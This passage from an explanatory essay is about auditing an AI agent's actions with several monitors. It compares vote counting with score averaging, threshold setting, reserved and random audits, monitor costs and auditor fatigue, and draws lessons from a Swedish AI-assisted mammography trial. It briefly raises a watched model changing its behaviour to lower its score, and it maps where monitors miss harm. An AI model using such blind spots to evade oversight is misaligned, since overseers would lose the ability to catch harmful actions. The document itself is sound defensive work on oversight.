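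Weighting the votes can break ties when monitors differ in skill, giving up to eight levels with three monitors, but these three are equally good, so they get equal weights and the ties remain. Breaking the ties by average score works much better. If the company audits every action with at least two flags and then the single-flag actions with the highest averages, it finds about 14. A company that has kept the scores could also rank every action by its average.

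Averages can tie too if the monitors give whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a batch of 100,000 actions may have hundreds of ties near the cut-off. Asking each monitor several times and averaging its answers gives finer scores. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores from each of the models they ran locally, which increases the number of possible values per model from 10 to 46 but requires five times as many model calls for every action.

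### Misplaced thresholds and lost information

Most of those 163 audits are wasted because the monitors' thresholds are too strict for a majority rule. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate may suit a monitor working alone, but only 37 actions then get two or more flags. The company can lower the thresholds until about 200 actions get that many. This raises each monitor's false-alarm rate from 1 to 2.5 per cent and its catch rate from 40 to 55 per cent. The majority rule then fills the budget without a lottery and finds about 11 harmful actions.

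When thresholds are set to fill the audit budget, the majority rule does best here among k-of-n rules with a shared threshold. It finds 11.4, compared with 11.0 for requiring all three flags and 6.7 for requiring any one.

Auditing the 200 highest averages finds about 15, twice as many as counting flags with the original thresholds. Of the 7.6 extra harmful actions, 3.9 come from setting the thresholds properly, which a company can do without giving up votes. The other 3.7 come from information that the flags discard, and a company can get these only by using the scores. A comparison that leaves the monitors at their usual thresholds would therefore make the advantage of averaging look about twice as large as it is. (These are long-run averages. In a single batch, the number that averaging finds would typically be about two higher or lower.)

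Correlated errors lower all of these numbers except the single monitor's. The next table shows how many of the 20 harmful actions each method finds when the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both harmful and harmless actions.

| Method | Independent | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor's highest scores | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Counting flags, original thresholds | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Majority, thresholds reset | 11.4 | 6.5 |
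| Averaging | 15.1 | 7.3 |

Averaging still comes first, but its lead over a properly set majority vote falls from 3.7 harmful actions to less than one. About 315 harmless actions now get at least two flags, compared with 30 before, so the company runs out of audits partway through the actions tied at two flags and never reaches those with one.

### Reserving some audits

The company can use some of its audits for something other than checking the highest averages. With independent monitors, auditing the top 150 finds 14.5 harmful actions and auditing the top 200 finds 15.1, so using the last 50 audits elsewhere gives up only 0.6.

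One good use of a limited audit budget is to check actions that a single monitor scores very high, in case no other monitor can detect the harm. Suppose a new kind of harm raises one monitor's score by 4 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. Auditing the 200 highest averages would catch about 28 per cent of it. Reserving 40 of those audits for the highest individual scores would catch at least 64 per cent. If the reserved audits keep turning up harmless actions, the company learns that the monitor is faulty and has lost only 40 audits per batch.

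Breast cancer screening has used a similar design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. An examination with an AI score above a set limit went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it.

The remaining 10 audits can go to a random sample of everything else, to estimate how much harm the ranking misses. But such a sample provides very weak evidence when harm is rare. If n random audits find nothing, the share of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). Even if the company found no harm in 1,000 random audits over 100 batches, the ranking could still be missing up to about 300 harmful actions per 100,000, while the batch in the example has only 20 in total.

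Sampling from the actions just below the cut-off is more efficient than sampling from all the remaining actions. Of the 5.5 harmful actions missed by auditing the 150 with the highest average scores, about 3.6 are among the next 1,000. Ten random audits from those 1,000 would find one about every 27 batches, compared with one every 1,800 batches if the company sampled from all the remaining actions. Each harmful action found would represent 100 in that group, since the company audits one in 100 of them. A company should still audit some actions from the bottom of the ranking, because harm that every monitor misses will be there.

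### More monitors or more audits?

With a fourth equally good, independent monitor, averaging finds 17.8 harmful actions instead of 15.1. The company would need about 950 audits instead of 200 to find as many with three monitors. Apollo Research reported a cost of 4 to 42 US cents per session for its recommended models, so scoring 100,000 sessions with the fourth monitor would cost $4,000 to $42,000. Adding the monitor is therefore cheaper than doing the extra audits if each audit costs more than about $5 at the low end of that range, or $56 at the high end. An audit that takes a skilled engineer an hour would cost more than $56.

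The answer can reverse if the monitors share errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the fourth monitor catches only 0.6 more harmful actions, and about 57 extra audits would catch as many. The monitor is then cheaper only if an audit costs more than a break-even price of $70 to $740. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes the cost of monitoring in one of its objectives, along with the benefit of catches and the cost of false alarms. A company can use the same calculation to decide whether to pay for an extra monitor.

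Running the fourth monitor on only the 2,000 actions with the highest averages from the other three cuts its cost by 98 per cent, to between $80 and $840. If the monitors are independent, this keeps nearly all of the gain, because an action outside the top 2,000 would need an extremely high fourth score to reach the top 200.

More audits may also make auditors worse at recognising harm. Doubling the budget to 400 audits raises the number of harmful actions audited only from 15.1 to 16.4. If the extra work makes auditors 10 per cent less likely to recognise harm, they will find fewer harmful actions than before. An auditor finds harm about once in 13 audits of actions selected by averaging, but only once in 340 audits of single-flag actions chosen at random. An auditor who has read hundreds of harmless actions could easily dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

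*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers catch planted errors. If the workload exceeds the cap, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Without a cap, backlogs can grow very large. Reviewers who get through 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags.

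Planted errors can keep auditors alert as well as measure their accuracy. Pistillo and colleagues cite US airport security, where a system adds fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI monitors' flags. They warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

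### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a Swedish trial that tested whether scores can direct scarce expert attention. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two breast screening groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

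The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers. The AI group met this standard because the upper end of the interval was 18 per cent more, but the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a negative result.

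*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765).

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how strongly the scores concentrated the cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give these figures for the AI group:

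| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

The system also marked roughly the top 1 per cent of examinations as extra high risk. These 490 examinations included 136 (56 per cent) of the 244 cancers that screening found in the AI group. A yes-or-no flag for a score of 10 would have grouped them with the other 2,385 examinations with that score, where cancer was about one-ninth as common.

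These figures may exaggerate how well the scores rank examinations, because the radiologists could see the scores. Their instructions were to recall women in the extra-high-risk group for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. Even so, in the full trial they recalled only 39 per cent of that group, so they didn't simply follow the score. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. The trial tested the visible scores, the marks and the second reading of high-risk examinations together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the second reading.

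The trial supports using scores to decide where experts should look most carefully, but an AI company's situation differs in several ways. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas nobody will read most of an agent's actions. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, about 32 times the rate of harmful actions in the example with 100,000 actions. Doctors could confirm cancers with biopsies, and many of the missed ones came to light within two years, but a company may never discover a harmful action its monitors missed. Unlike a tumour, a watched model might change its behaviour to get a lower score. The trial also used a single AI system, so it provides no evidence on whether averaging several systems' scores works better than counting their flags.
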